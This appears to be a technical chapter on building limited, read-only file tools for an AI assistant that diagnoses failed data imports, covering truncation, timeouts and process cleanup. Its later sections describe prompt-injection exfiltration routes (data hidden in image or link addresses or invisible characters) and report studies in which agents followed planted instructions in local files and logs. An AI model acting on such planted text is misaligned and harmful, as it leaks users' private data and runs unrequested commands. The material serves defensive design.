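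`search_text` should return the text around a match, because the first 500 characters of a line are useless if the match is three million characters in. It also has to carry a few characters over from one piece of the line to the next, or it will miss a match that straddles the boundary.

### How silent truncation leads to a wrong diagnosis

Suppose the import rejects several hundred records every night because of invalid postcodes, logs an error for each and carries on. Last night it rejected 640 records, then logged a final error and stopped because the disk was full. The assistant searches `import.log` for `ERROR`, and `search_text` returns the first 50 of 641 matches without indicating that there are more.

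All 50 errors are about postcodes. The assistant concludes that invalid postcodes caused the failure and quotes several as evidence. The engineer asks the customer to correct the data, and the next night the import fails again because the disk is still full. The assistant's reasoning would have been sound if there had been only 50 errors, and nothing in the result showed that there were more.

This kind of error is easy to introduce by accident. ironclaw's directory listings have a `truncated` field, which the code sets to true if it has collected more than 500 entries. But the code stops collecting at 500, so the field is never true, and a directory with 5,000 files appears to have only 500. The code also sorts the entries after cutting the list, so which files are missing depends on the order in which the operating system returns them. To find out whether anything remains, a tool has to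 look for one more item than it returns, as `read_page` does.

Claude Code had a related fault before version 2.1.208. According to Anthropic, the total from its search tool's counting mode covered only the files in the shortened list. An assistant counting errors in the logs could have received a plausible number that was far too low.

A useful notice describes what is missing and how to get it:

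| What happened | Notice |
|---|---|
| More lines remain | Lines 1–200 shown. More follow: use start=201 |
| The text reached the size limit | Lines 1–143 shown (24,000 characters). Continue with start=144 |
| A line was too long | [first 500 characters of a longer line] |
| Too many matches | First 25 and last 25 of 641 matches shown. Use more specific text to see others |
| The search reached the disk limit | Searched only the last 200 MB of a 3.1 GB file |
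| The search reached the entry limit | Stopped after 10,000 entries. This search is incomplete |

If a search stops early without finding anything, the harness must not return the ordinary "No matches" message. It should also put notices in a field separate from the file's text, because someone could plant a line in a log file saying that a search was complete. The separate field makes a fake notice less convincing, though it may still mislead a model.

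### Start, end or matches

The part of a file that the tool returns first matters a great deal, because the agent may never ask for more. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Petrova and colleagues which found that agents rarely request the rest of a response that was too long.

When `read_file` returns only part of a file, it should return the start of a settings file. For a failed import, the end of the log is usually more useful, because the error that stopped the program tends to be among the last lines. `read_file` therefore needs a `from_end` parameter. When it is true, the harness skips to a point near the end of the file and reads from there, without reading the gigabytes before it. When a search covers a file larger than the disk limit, it is likewise better to search the last 200 MB than the first.

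Returning both ends of a list of matches takes little memory, because the tool keeps only the first 25 and a rolling list of the latest 25. In the example with the postcodes, the disk error would have been the last match shown. This method could still miss a decisive error in the middle of the list, but the notice would show that 591 matches were missing.

### Pages that stay in place

The log of a stopped import no longer grows, but other programs may still be writing to files in the same directory. When a program adds lines to the end of a file, line numbers counted from the end change, while those counted from the start stay correct. If the assistant reads the last 200 lines, the program adds 50, and the assistant then asks for lines 201 to 400 from the end, 50 of the lines it gets will be ones it has already read. `read_file` should therefore return the byte position where a page begins,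 so that the assistant can ask for the lines before that position.

Many servers also rename a log at midnight and start an empty one under the old name. If that happens between two calls, `start=201` refers to a different file. The harness can detect this with the two numbers that identify a file on Linux, which it already compares for `.env`. It returns them with the first page, and the assistant sends them back with the next call. If they no longer match, or the file is now shorter than the requested start position, the harness reports that the log has changed. If the assistant altered these values, it could only cause an error or read another part of a file it is already allowed to read.

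Each page of a directory listing should start after the last name on the previous page, not at a numbered position. If the first page shows 500 entries and a program deletes one of them before the next call, entry 501 becomes entry 500, and a page that starts at position 501 will skip it.

### SWE-agent's experiments

The best-known tests of such limits are in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which describes an agent that repairs faults in software projects with tools designed for a language model instead of a person. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 12.47% of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from twelve Python projects. A problem counts as solved if the project's tests pass after the repair. The best earlier system, which retrieved relevant files and asked a model for a repair in one step, had solved 3.8%.

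SWE-agent's file viewer showed at most 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the file's length and the number of lines above and below. The agent could scroll or jump to a line. The search tools returned up to 50 results, but if there were more, they returned none and suggested a more specific search. The harness kept the five latest tool outputs in full and reduced each older one to a single line.

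Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time and ran the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows results one by one | 12.0% |
| No search tools | 15.7% |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
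| Editor doesn't check syntax | 15.0% |
| No editor | 10.3% |
| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Plain shell, without a worked example | 7.3% |

The agent did worse when it saw too little of a file, and worse still when it saw the whole file. It also did worse with a search tool that showed one result at a time than with no search tool, because it tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or context window. This seems to conflict with the finding that agents rarely ask for more of a long response, but both findings suggest that the first result should contain enough to act on.

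The agent without search tools solved only seven fewer problems out of 300 than the complete version, which could be chance. The agent that was shown whole files solved sixteen fewer, which is less likely to be chance. The 100-line window came from a separate test on 37 problems, where GPT-4 Turbo did better with 100 lines than with 200 under all four combinations of the other settings. For Claude 3 Opus, neither size was consistently better, so the best window probably depended on the model.

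The paper's introduction reports that SWE-agent gained 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell agent, but that shell agent had no worked example. The gain was 7 points when both agents had one and 9 when neither did. SWE-agent could also still run ordinary Linux commands, so the experiment shows that well-designed tools helped an agent that had a shell, but not what happens when an agent has only the tools.

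### What later models have changed

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, say SWE-agent's conclusion about the shell is partly out of date. They point to mini-SWE-agent, a program of about a hundred lines that gives the model only bash. It solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a different subset of the same benchmark. When they tested Claude Code and Codex with three different sets of tools, success rates differed by less than three percentage points, and the choice of tools mostly affected cost. Codex saved money partly by writing code that limited how much output each call produced.

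Newer models seem to depend less on a viewer that shows exactly 100 lines, and some can limit their own output when allowed to write code. The import assistant can't write code, so its tools have to set the limits. Memory use and the amount of attacker-written text don't depend on how capable the model is.

Long results can still make answers worse, although much of the evidence comes from models that are no longer current. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), accuracy on questions about structured data fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large as the data grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that models correctly answered 36.0% of questions about concise tool responses, and 25.3% when the responses were much longer. The longer responses mixed the relevant details with a lot of irrelevant structure, as most logs do.

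But a very small cap can also reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues gave models 158 multiple-choice questions to answer with a geochemistry simulator, whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. In one version, the harness pasted the report into the conversation, cutting the middle if necessary to keep it within 100,000 characters. In the other, it returned only an index of the report's sections, and the model had to choose which ones to open.

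With the index, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and by 7.9 points for GPT-5.2. The 7.9-point drop could be due to chance. However, in a further test that continued the same simulations with each kind of delivery, GPT-5.2 lost 9.4 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss.

The GPT models often didn't open the report. In 42–60% of runs, they answered from other files that they had asked the simulator to write. These files held the same values with more digits, and the models tended to cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. Telling the models to round correctly didn't help. Telling them that the report was the authoritative source helped, as did pasting in every report that fitted within 100,000 characters.

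The import assistant can't create files, but it could make a similar mistake by answering from a short summary log without opening `import.log`. The engineer can guard against this by naming the authoritative log in the tool's description. The tools should also return the text itself when it fits under the cap, and return indexes and file paths only when it doesn't.

### Limits in current tools

The limits in Claude Code's documentation from September 2026, those in ironclaw 0.5.0 and those in the 2024 version of SWE-agent differ most in what the model gets when a result is too long:

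| Tool | Limit | What the model gets beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `Read` | a fixed number of tokens | the first page, a `PARTIAL view` notice and how to continue; an error if the call specified its own range |
| Claude Code, `Glob` | 100 files | 100 files and a notice |
| Claude Code, `Bash`, command succeeded | about 30,000 characters | a short preview from the start and the path of a saved copy |
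| Claude Code, `Bash`, command failed | about 10,000 characters | an excerpt from the start and the end, without a saved copy |
| ironclaw, `read_file` | files of 1 MB | a refusal |
| ironclaw, `list_dir` | 500 entries | 500 entries, without a notice |
| SWE-agent, file viewer | 100 lines | 100 lines and the number above and below |
| SWE-agent, search | 50 results | no results, and advice to narrow the search |

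Claude Code's limit of 30,000 characters is about 7,500 tokens, close to the 6,000 suggested for the import assistant. Claude Code saves a copy of long command output because it would otherwise be lost. A file tool doesn't need to save a copy, since the log is already on disk and the assistant can read another part of it.

When a search finds more than 50 results, SWE-agent shows none of them. This saves tokens, but the agent has to make another call even when the first few matches would have answered the question. For the import assistant, a partial list with an accurate total is probably better, because a total of 641 suggests that most of the errors are routine.

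The engineer can test each limit with one input that just meets it and one that just exceeds it, such as logs of 200 and 201 lines, or a directory with as many entries as a listing allows and another with one more. A directory of 501 files would have exposed the fault in ironclaw's listings. The engineer should also have the tools read a file of several gigabytes with no line breaks and confirm that their memory use stays flat.

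## Stopping calls that take too long

The output limits restrict how much a call reads, but not how long the reading takes. `search_text` may read up to 200 MB, which takes about a second on a fast local disk and 100 seconds over a connection that delivers 2 MB a second. `find_files` may visit 10,000 entries, which takes 50 seconds on a slow network disk at 5 milliseconds per entry. If the disk stops responding, the call may never finish, and the engineer is left waiting for the assistant to reply.

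Trần (2025), in *Rovodev not responding after calling grep_file_content and grep_file_path*, reported both kinds of failure in an agent from the software company Atlassian. When the agent explored a folder with many files or a complex structure, `grep_file_content` stopped with an error after 60 seconds and the agent carried on, but `grep_file_path` froze the agent.

### Search patterns that take exponential time

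If the tool accepts regular expressions, a search can also hang even on a small file on a fast disk. In a regular expression, `+` means "one or more of the preceding item". Suppose the assistant searches for a customer number made of zeros and a final 7 using `(0+)+7`. The second plus is redundant, because `0+7` finds the same text. But it can make the search very slow in a backtracking matcher, which tries one way of fitting the pattern to the text and, if that fails, goes back and tries another.

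Suppose the log contains `000` with no 7 after it. The matcher can take the zeros as one group or several, and it can stop before the last zero. It looks for a 7 after each of these attempts and fails every time:

```
(000)    (00)(0)    (00)    (0)(00)    (0)(0)(0)    (0)(0)    (0)
```

That makes seven attempts for three zeros. For *n* zeros there are 2ⁿ − 1, counting only the attempts that begin at the first zero:

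| Zeros | Attempts | Time at 10 million attempts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | under a microsecond |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 107 seconds |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 30 hours |

Some matchers avoid the slowdown in this example with shortcuts, such as first checking whether the text contains a 7. Other patterns are slow despite those shortcuts. Even short text can cause the problem, and an import log could plausibly contain a customer's record padded with forty zeros.

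A linear-time matcher reads the text once and tracks every place in the pattern it could have reached. Every way of matching the three zeros leads to the same place, where the next character may be another zero or a 7, so the matcher records that place once. Forty zeros take about forty steps. The time to check a line grows at most in proportion to the pattern's length times the line's length.

Ripgrep's default matcher works this way, as does the one in Go's standard library. Both lack a few features as a result, such as the ability to require that a later part of the text repeat an earlier part. Ripgrep has an option that supports those features by switching to a backtracking matcher, so the harness should never pass that option.

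`search_text` avoids the problem because it looks for exact text. `find_files`, however, accepts patterns with `*`, and a simple matcher for these can backtrack too. A pattern such as `*0*0*0*0*0*7` makes it try many ways of matching the zeros in the pattern to zeros in a long file name. Python's standard function for such patterns had this fault until version 3.9.

Python's regular expressions still backtrack. In the standard build of Python, no other thread can run Python code during a match, so a timer in another thread of the same process can't stop the match.

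### Stopping waiting, cancelling and killing

When a call has run too long, a harness can respond in three ways that developers often confuse:

- It can stop waiting, return an error to the model and go on to the next call. The tool keeps working.
- It can ask the tool to cancel. This works if the tool looks for such messages while it is busy, which a tool stuck in a disk read or a backtracking match doesn't do.
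- It can have the operating system end the tool's process, which works without the tool's cooperation.

A client-side timeout guarantees only that the harness stops waiting. The Ruby library's version of Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* describes what happens when a program cancels a call. The library wakes the waiting code with a `CancelledError`, but the thread that was talking to the server stays blocked until the server responds or the program closes the connection. On the newer kind of connection, where each request is independent, the cancellation message can't reach the running request, so the server completes the work even though the program gets the error.

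Suppose a search of `/srv/app/logs` takes 60 seconds, and the harness stops waiting after 10 but leaves the search running. If the assistant retries after each timeout, a new search starts every 10 seconds. By the time the first search finishes, five more are running, and about six run at once from then on.

That count assumes the searches don't slow each other down. If each needs exclusive use of the disk for 60 seconds, the assistant adds work six times faster than the disk can complete it. After two minutes it has started twelve searches, which need 720 seconds of disk time, but only 120 seconds have passed. The disk then stays busy for another ten minutes, perhaps into the next import. In practice the searches usually finish sooner, because Linux keeps recently read files in memory for later searches to reuse, but this helps less when the logs are larger than the memory.

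Agents do retry like this. In *Tool call timed out after 25000ms*, a 2025 thread on Cursor's forum, a user shows an agent's search timing out after 25 seconds. The agent's next messages introduced "a more targeted search", which also timed out, and then "a more focused search". A second user described several kinds of search timing out after 5 seconds each. The thread doesn't show whether the abandoned searches kept running.

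### Four limits, from the inside out

The remedy is to end the work before the harness stops waiting for it. The file tools already run in a small MCP server under the `import-reader` account. The server can start a separate worker process for each call, which makes it possible to end one call without disturbing the others:

| Limit | Example | Enforced by | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline inside the tool | 8 seconds | the worker | the worker returns what it has found so far |
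| Forced end | 10 seconds | the MCP server | the server kills the worker and every program it started |
| Client-side timeout | 15 seconds | the harness | the harness cancels the call and stops waiting |
| Session budget | 120 seconds | the harness | the harness refuses further file calls |

For the deadline, the worker notes the time when it starts and checks the clock as it goes. In `read_page`, the function that returns part of a file, this takes two more lines inside the loop:

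```
if time.monotonic() > deadline:
    return shown, "time limit"
```

`time.monotonic` keeps counting steadily if someone corrects the server's clock during the call. The check runs only between one piece of the file and the next, so it can't interrupt a single read that never returns. The server deals with that case:

```
worker = subprocess.Popen(WORKER, stdin=subprocess.PIPE,
                          stdout=subprocess.PIPE,
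                          start_new_session=True)
try:
    result, _ = worker.communicate(request, timeout=10)
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    os.killpg(worker.pid, signal.SIGKILL)
    try:
        worker.wait(timeout=1)
        result = ENDED
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
        result = STUCK
```

`start_new_session` puts the worker in a new process group, a set of processes that can all receive the same signal. If the worker starts ripgrep, ripgrep joins the group, and `killpg` ends both. Killing only the worker would leave ripgrep reading the disk. The server has to kill them because the harness runs under the engineer's account, and Linux doesn't let it kill processes that belong to `import-reader`.

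Python's `subprocess.run` has its own timeout, but on Linux the timeout kills only the program that `subprocess.run` started. `subprocess.run` then waits for that program to end, however long that takes.

Some harnesses ask a search to stop before killing it. *Chapter 5*, an unofficial account of how coding agents search files, describes a tool that sends a termination request after 20 seconds and kills the search 5 seconds later. The delay gives a program that writes files time to leave them in a consistent state. A read-only worker writes no files, so the server can kill it immediately.

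The inner limits must be shorter so that each layer has time to report to the next. A worker that stops itself at 8 seconds has 2 seconds to send its partial results. If the results don't arrive in that time, the server kills the worker and still has several seconds to report this to the harness.

Suppose the engineer reversed the timeouts, giving the harness 8 seconds and the worker 15. The worker would keep searching for 7 seconds after the harness stopped waiting, and the harness would discard the results. A model that retried immediately after each timeout would keep about two searches running at the same time.

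The session budget limits the total time spent on file calls to 120 seconds, in case the model keeps making slow calls that each end on time. The harness adds up the duration of every file call, including calls that run in parallel, so the budget allows fifteen calls that reach the 8-second deadline. Ordinary calls finish in a fraction of a second, so a normal diagnosis shouldn't come near the limit. When the budget runs out, the assistant can still write its answer.

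### Processes that Linux can't kill yet

On Linux, a kill signal from the server can interrupt a process during many disk waits, including most of those on NFS, a common system for sharing disks over a network. In other disk waits, the process is in a state called uninterruptible sleep, which the `ps` command marks with a `D`, and the signal takes effect only when the wait ends. A failing disk or a faulty driver can leave a process stuck in this state for hours.

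The code above therefore waits only one second after the kill and then returns `STUCK`. The server should record which directory the worker was reading and refuse further calls to that directory until the worker exits. Otherwise, every retry would add another stuck worker, which uses almost no processor time but keeps its memory.

If the logs are on NFS, an administrator can mount them with the `soft` option, which makes a read fail with an error after a set number of attempts. Programs that write to a soft mount may lose data, but on a read-only mount the assistant only gets an error it can report. The administrator can also copy the logs to a local disk before the assistant starts, if they fit.

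### The MCP rules and current defaults

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* sets out the July 2026 specification's rules on timeouts. Most of these rules use SHOULD, which allows exceptions, rather than MUST.

A client, such as the harness, should set a timeout for every request. When the time is up, it should cancel the request and stop waiting. On a local connection through standard input and output, the client must cancel by sending a message with the request's identifier. Over HTTP, it closes the response stream, which the server must treat as a cancellation.

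When the client sends a cancellation message, the server should stop the work, free its resources and send no response. But the server may ignore the message if the request "cannot be cancelled", so it can follow the specification and still finish a 60-second search. The client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled.

A long-running tool can send progress messages, and the client may restart its timeout each time one arrives. The client should still enforce a maximum total time, because a search stuck in a loop could report progress forever. The import assistant's tools don't need progress messages because every call ends within seconds.

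Developers don't automatically get that maximum. According to Model Context Protocol's *Type Alias RequestOptions*, progress doesn't reset the timeout in version 1 of the TypeScript library unless developers turn on `resetTimeoutOnProgress`. They then also have to set `maxTotalTimeout` to get an upper limit.

Current harnesses have very different defaults. The figures for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Environment variables* and its reference for tools, and those for Codex from OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*:

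| Harness and tool | Default limit | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `Bash` | 2 minutes | the model can request up to 10; most commands then continue in the background |
| Claude Code, `Glob` | 20 seconds | 60 seconds in WSL, which runs Linux programs on Windows |
| Claude Code, MCP tools | about 28 hours | a call moves to the background after 2 minutes; the harness aborts it after 30 minutes without a message from a local server, or 5 from a network server |
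| Codex, MCP tools | 60 seconds | adjustable for each server |
| Cursor, MCP tools | 60 seconds | progress messages don't extend it |

The row for Cursor comes from a reply in the company's forum thread *ACP MCP client should reset JSON-RPC tool-call timeout on notifications/progress*. The user who started the thread also suspected that time spent waiting for approval counted towards the 60 seconds. A harness should start the clock after approval, so that a call doesn't time out because a person took too long to approve it.

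Moving a shell command to the background makes sense for a long build, and Claude Code gives the model the command's task number so the model can stop it later. But a search moved to the background also keeps running after the timeout. According to Anthropic, a command started by the main conversation keeps running even after the assistant has given its final answer. Claude Code does stop a few kinds of command at the timeout, including any that runs `git`.

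An engineer who connects the import tools to Claude Code should set that server's client-side timeout in `.mcp.json`. The value is in milliseconds, so 15 seconds is 15000. Anthropic states that Claude Code ignores values below 1,000 in this file, so entering 15 leaves the default of about 28 hours in place. The equivalent Codex setting is in seconds.

### What to tell the model after a timeout

The user in the Cursor thread complained that the message gave "no clue" about what had timed out or why. The agent had no more information than the user and reasonably guessed that a narrower search would be faster.

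That guess is often wrong when the agent makes the search pattern more specific but searches the same directory. To search `/srv/app/logs` for `disk full on volume 3`, the tool has to read the same files as it does for `disk`. The error message that Trần received included the advice to use "a more specific pattern", which helps when there are too many matches but may not save any time. The message should instead recommend a smaller directory or a single file. Like the notices for the output limits, it should also make clear that the search is incomplete.

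| Situation | Message |
|---|---|
| The worker reached its deadline | Stopped after 8 seconds: searched 212 of 1,940 files, newest first. 3 matches so far. Search one file or a smaller directory |
| The server killed the worker | Ended after 10 seconds with no result. Don't repeat this search. Try one file |
| The worker is stuck | The disk holding /srv/app/logs/archive is not responding. Narrowing the search won't help. Report this to the user |
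| The harness stopped waiting | No reply from the file tools after 15 seconds. The call may still be running |
| The budget is used up | No file calls left in this session. Answer from what you have read, and list what you couldn't check |

Searching the newest files first makes a partial result more useful, since last night's failure is probably recorded in one of them. A message that a disk isn't responding may be enough to diagnose the failure, because the import may have stopped while waiting for the same disk.

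The model may not follow the advice, so the harness should also reject a call once identical calls have timed out twice. Allowing one repeat makes sense because a disk can recover from a brief stall.

A call can time out even when the search was fast. *Rg/grep issue in sandbox*, a June 2026 report on Cursor's forum, describes ripgrep searches that finished in under a second, but the shell tool didn't detect that they had finished and moved them to the background after 30 seconds. An engineer who sees frequent timeouts on small directories should check the harness before the disk.

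### Testing that no work survives

Because the tools have their own account, leftover processes are easy to find. The command `pgrep -u import-reader` lists every process the account is running. When no call is in progress, the list should contain only the server.

For the main test, the engineer adds a faulty worker that ignores its deadline and starts a second program, which sleeps for five minutes. The harness calls the worker, and 12 seconds later a script checks the process list to confirm that both programs are gone. If the engineer temporarily replaces `killpg` with a call that kills only the worker, the second program should still be running and the test should fail.

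The next test calls the faulty worker ten times in a row and counts the workers once a second. Because calls run one at a time, the count should never exceed one. A longer run of the same test checks that the harness starts refusing calls once their total time reaches the 120-second budget. Another test kills the harness during a slow call, since it could crash or an engineer could stop it at that point. The server and its worker should both end within about 10 seconds.

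To test late responses, the engineer can replace the server with a small program that waits 16 seconds before it replies. The harness should report a timeout at 15 seconds and discard the reply, even if another call is in progress when the late reply arrives. To test slow patterns, the engineer can create a file whose name is two hundred zeros and call `find_files` with the pattern `*0*0*0*0*0*0*0*0*7`. The call should return almost immediately.

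A disk that stops responding is harder to simulate. On a test machine, an administrator can put a copy of the logs on a volume managed by Linux's device mapper and freeze it with `dmsetup suspend`. The test should then list a directory that no program has opened since the volume was mounted, because Linux might otherwise return the listing from memory. The server should report the disk as unresponsive and refuse a second call to that disk without starting another worker. After `dmsetup resume`, the stuck worker should disappear within a second or two, and the same listing should succeed.

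## What read-only access still leaves open

With all four limits in place, the import assistant can't change a file, leave its two directories, fill its context window with one call or keep a disk busy long after a timeout. Many developers would let such an assistant read without supervision, because reading changes nothing. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeGen, an agent built by the Brazilian software company Zup. CodeGen can read and edit files and run shell commands. In approval mode, developers confirm every edit and command, but reads go ahead without a prompt.

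Pinto and colleagues give two reasons not to require approval for reads. Reads "carry no risk of modifying the environment", and a prompt for each one would slow developers down too much. Both are fair, and the prompts would also add to approval fatigue. But the first covers only changes to files, and a read can still do harm by disclosing a file's contents.

An agent with read-only access can still leak secrets, and a leak can't be undone the way a deleted log can be restored from a backup. If the agent reads a password, the harness sends it to the model's provider with every later request and may also save it in a session log. If someone notices the leak, an engineer can replace the password, but can't replace a customer's address or medical history. Leaks made up 17% of the damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

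The text an agent reads can also influence what it does next. If CodeGen reads a planted instruction in approval mode, the developer still gets an approval prompt before any command runs, but in autonomous mode there may be no prompt. The import assistant cannot run commands, so the remaining risk depends on what else it can do if misled.

### What an attacker needs to steal data

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have:

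- access to private data
- exposure to text the attacker wrote
- a channel out, meaning some way for data to reach the attacker

Each of the four limits affects these conditions differently:

| Limit | Access to private data | Exposure to attacker-written text | Channel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | no effect | no effect | removes those the shell provided |
| Directory allowlist | reduced to two directories | reduced to two directories, including `import.log` | no effect |
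| Output cap | less per call | less per call | no effect |
| Timeouts and session budget | little effect, since most reads are fast | little effect | no effect |

The allowlist does the most to protect private data, especially once the engineer has moved the password file out of the two allowed directories. But those directories will always hold some private data, such as the customer records that the import rejected. The assistant's job includes reading those records, so it can't avoid attacker-written text either. The engineer can therefore reduce the risk most by limiting how the assistant can send data out.

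Secrets can leak without an attacker. The assistant might quote an access token from a settings file because it seemed relevant to the failure, and the engineer might forward the answer without noticing the token.

### Why an output cap doesn't protect a key

An output cap limits how much text a call returns, but a secret's value has little to do with its length. A 32-byte encryption key is 44 characters long in Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. The import assistant's cap of 24,000 characters would let through more than 500 such keys in one call. A cap low enough to stop a call from returning even one whole key would be less than half the length of an average log line. The assistant could still read the key in pieces, which would take five calls with a cap of ten characters.

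Output caps help against bulk theft. If a customer record takes 100 characters, one call returns 240 records, and copying a million records takes more than 4,000 calls. The session budget might stop that many calls, or someone might notice them, but neither is likely when one call is enough to copy a key.

### Channels that remain without a shell

Removing the shell stops the assistant from running a program that uploads a file. Other features of the same session may still send data out:

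| Channel | How data could leave | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that fetches web pages | the server receives the requested address, including any data in it | leave the tool out |
| Email, chat or ticket tool | in the text of a message | leave the tool out, or fix the recipient and have a person approve the text |
| Image in the answer | the chat window contacts the image's server when it displays the answer | display answers as plain text |
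| Link in the answer | the engineer's browser sends the address when the engineer clicks | don't make links clickable |
| Another agent in the session | an agent with more tools follows an instruction passed on in a summary | withhold those tools from the whole session |
| The engineer | by pasting the answer into a ticket that outsiders can read | check for secrets before sharing |

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a customer service chatbot with legitimate access to a customer's data. A malicious prompt makes the chatbot put that data into the address of a link or image. The image is more dangerous because nobody has to click on it. The paper also warns that an email assistant could hide data in invisible characters, so a careful person could approve the message without seeing them. A harness can remove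 such characters before it displays or sends anything.

Closing one channel, such as a file tool, achieves little if another, such as a shell, stays open. Pinto and colleagues concluded from their work on CodeGen that a safety policy has to cover all tools together. For example, removing the web tool still leaves a way to contact an outside server if the chat window can load images.

The import assistant needs none of these channels. If its session has only the five file tools and the harness displays plain text, data can leave only through the engineer or in what the harness sends to the model's provider. A sandbox can block network access as a second barrier.

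### Five designs for a file assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through a similar case, an assistant that helps someone find and organize files on a computer. A user might ask it to find all tax-related PDFs and move them to one folder. The attacker controls the contents and names of some files, and wants the assistant to run harmful commands or leak data. The paper compares five designs:

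| Design | Usefulness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a shell | can in principle do every task, but might delete many files by accident | any file it reads could make it run an attacker's code, perhaps even if only commands like `find` are allowed |
| The user confirms each command | tedious, with many commands that only experts understand | an attacker can probably make a harmful command look innocent |
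| The model chooses from actions written in advance | loses most of the model's ability to search by meaning | immune to planted text, because the model never sees any file data |
| The model commits to a plan before reading | difficult if a later step depends on an earlier result | planted text can't add commands, but can misuse the planned ones |
| A separate model reads each file and returns a restricted value | works only if the task can be split up this way | a planted instruction affects only the result for its own file |

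A fixed plan does not rule out misuse. If the plan allows only `find` and `mv`, which search for and move files, a planted instruction could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

If the import assistant could only run actions written in advance, it would be a script that prints the last 200 lines of the log, leaving the diagnosis to the engineer. A fixed plan would also work badly, because the assistant often can't know which settings file to open until it reads the error message.

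The import assistant reads freely and chooses its next call based on what it has read, but it has no tool that acts on the result. This design is not one of the five. The paper's general principle is that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The five file tools meet this requirement if the session has no other tools. The paper also requires that the agent's output not cause harm later, which read-only tools can't guarantee.

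### A separate model for each file

In the design with separate readers, a controller model has the tools but never receives the contents of a file. For each file, the harness starts a separate model call, the reader, and gives it the file's text and a fixed question. The reader has no tools. Ordinary code passes the reader's reply to the controller only if it is on a list of permitted values, and otherwise discards it.

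Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If one model did everything, instructions in a malicious file could make it read other files and email them to the attacker. Instead, a separate model call can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is then counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by supplying a real one.

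On the import server, a reader could take one page of `import.log` and answer in this form:

```
{"cause": "disk_full", "line": 3118}
```

The harness accepts a reply only if `cause` is one of eight values, such as `disk_full`, `login_failed`, `other` and `none`, and `line` exists in the log. With 3,120 lines, that allows 8 × 3,120 = 24,960 different replies, so each reply can carry at most log₂ 24,960, or about 14.6 bits. A 32-byte key has 256 bits, so passing it on would take at least 18 replies. The reader also sees only one page of the log, so it can't reveal secrets from other files. The harness can then show line 3118 to the engineer directly from the file, without passing it to the controller.

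File names need the same care because an attacker may have chosen them. If customers name the files they upload, the harness should give the controller a label such as `file 12` instead of the name. It can look up the real name when it shows the result to the engineer.

This protection has several costs for the import assistant:

- A log of 3,120 lines with an average of 120 characters fills 16 pages, so reading all of it takes 16 model calls. An assistant that reads freely might find the error on the last page and stop.
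- A reader can't connect a disk warning on page 3 with a crash on page 16.
- The controller can't follow a clue that the engineer didn't anticipate. If the log mentions a settings file, the reader can pass this on only by choosing from a list of files that the harness supplied.
- An unusual failure comes back as `other`, and the engineer has to read the log.

If the assistant has only file tools and answers in plain text, these drawbacks probably outweigh the benefit. The benefit is greater if it also has to open a support ticket or email a customer, because ordinary code could then write the message from the value of `cause`, and no text from the log would reach the model that sends it.

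### How often agents follow planted text

Several studies published in 2026 measured prompt injection, but only in agents that could take actions. Their results therefore show how readily a model follows planted text, not how much damage a read-only agent would do.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts for email and chat. In 50 of the 169 cases, the agent received a harmless request to inspect files and came across an attack in a local file called `handoff_todo.txt`. The attackers' goals included finding the details of a cryptocurrency wallet and emailing them to an outside address. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved its goal:

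| Model | Attack in a local file | Attack in a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 34% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 50% | 0% |

Both columns cover the same five goals and the same ten ways of presenting the attack. Most of the models were more easily misled by a file on their own server than by a web page, which is a concern for an assistant that reads local logs. The file was named as a to-do list, which may have made the models more likely to act on its contents. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the runs, and even zero successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

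*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tests the situation closest to the failed import. Its agents investigated faults by reading cloud logs, some of which contained commands disguised as repair instructions. The agents had three tools for reading and two for running commands, and the harness intercepted the commands. Each of eight models faced 32 attacks, with five runs per attack.

When the prompt allowed agents to fix problems, they issued the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When the prompt told them to report problems without fixing them, seven of the models issued it in fewer than 2% of runs, but Llama still issued it in 30%. A report-only instruction is therefore worth including, but it doesn't replace removing the tools.

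Recognizing an attack was not enough to prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 115 of 160 runs and never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 runs. Microsoft's prompt-injection scanner detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text when it was not in a log.

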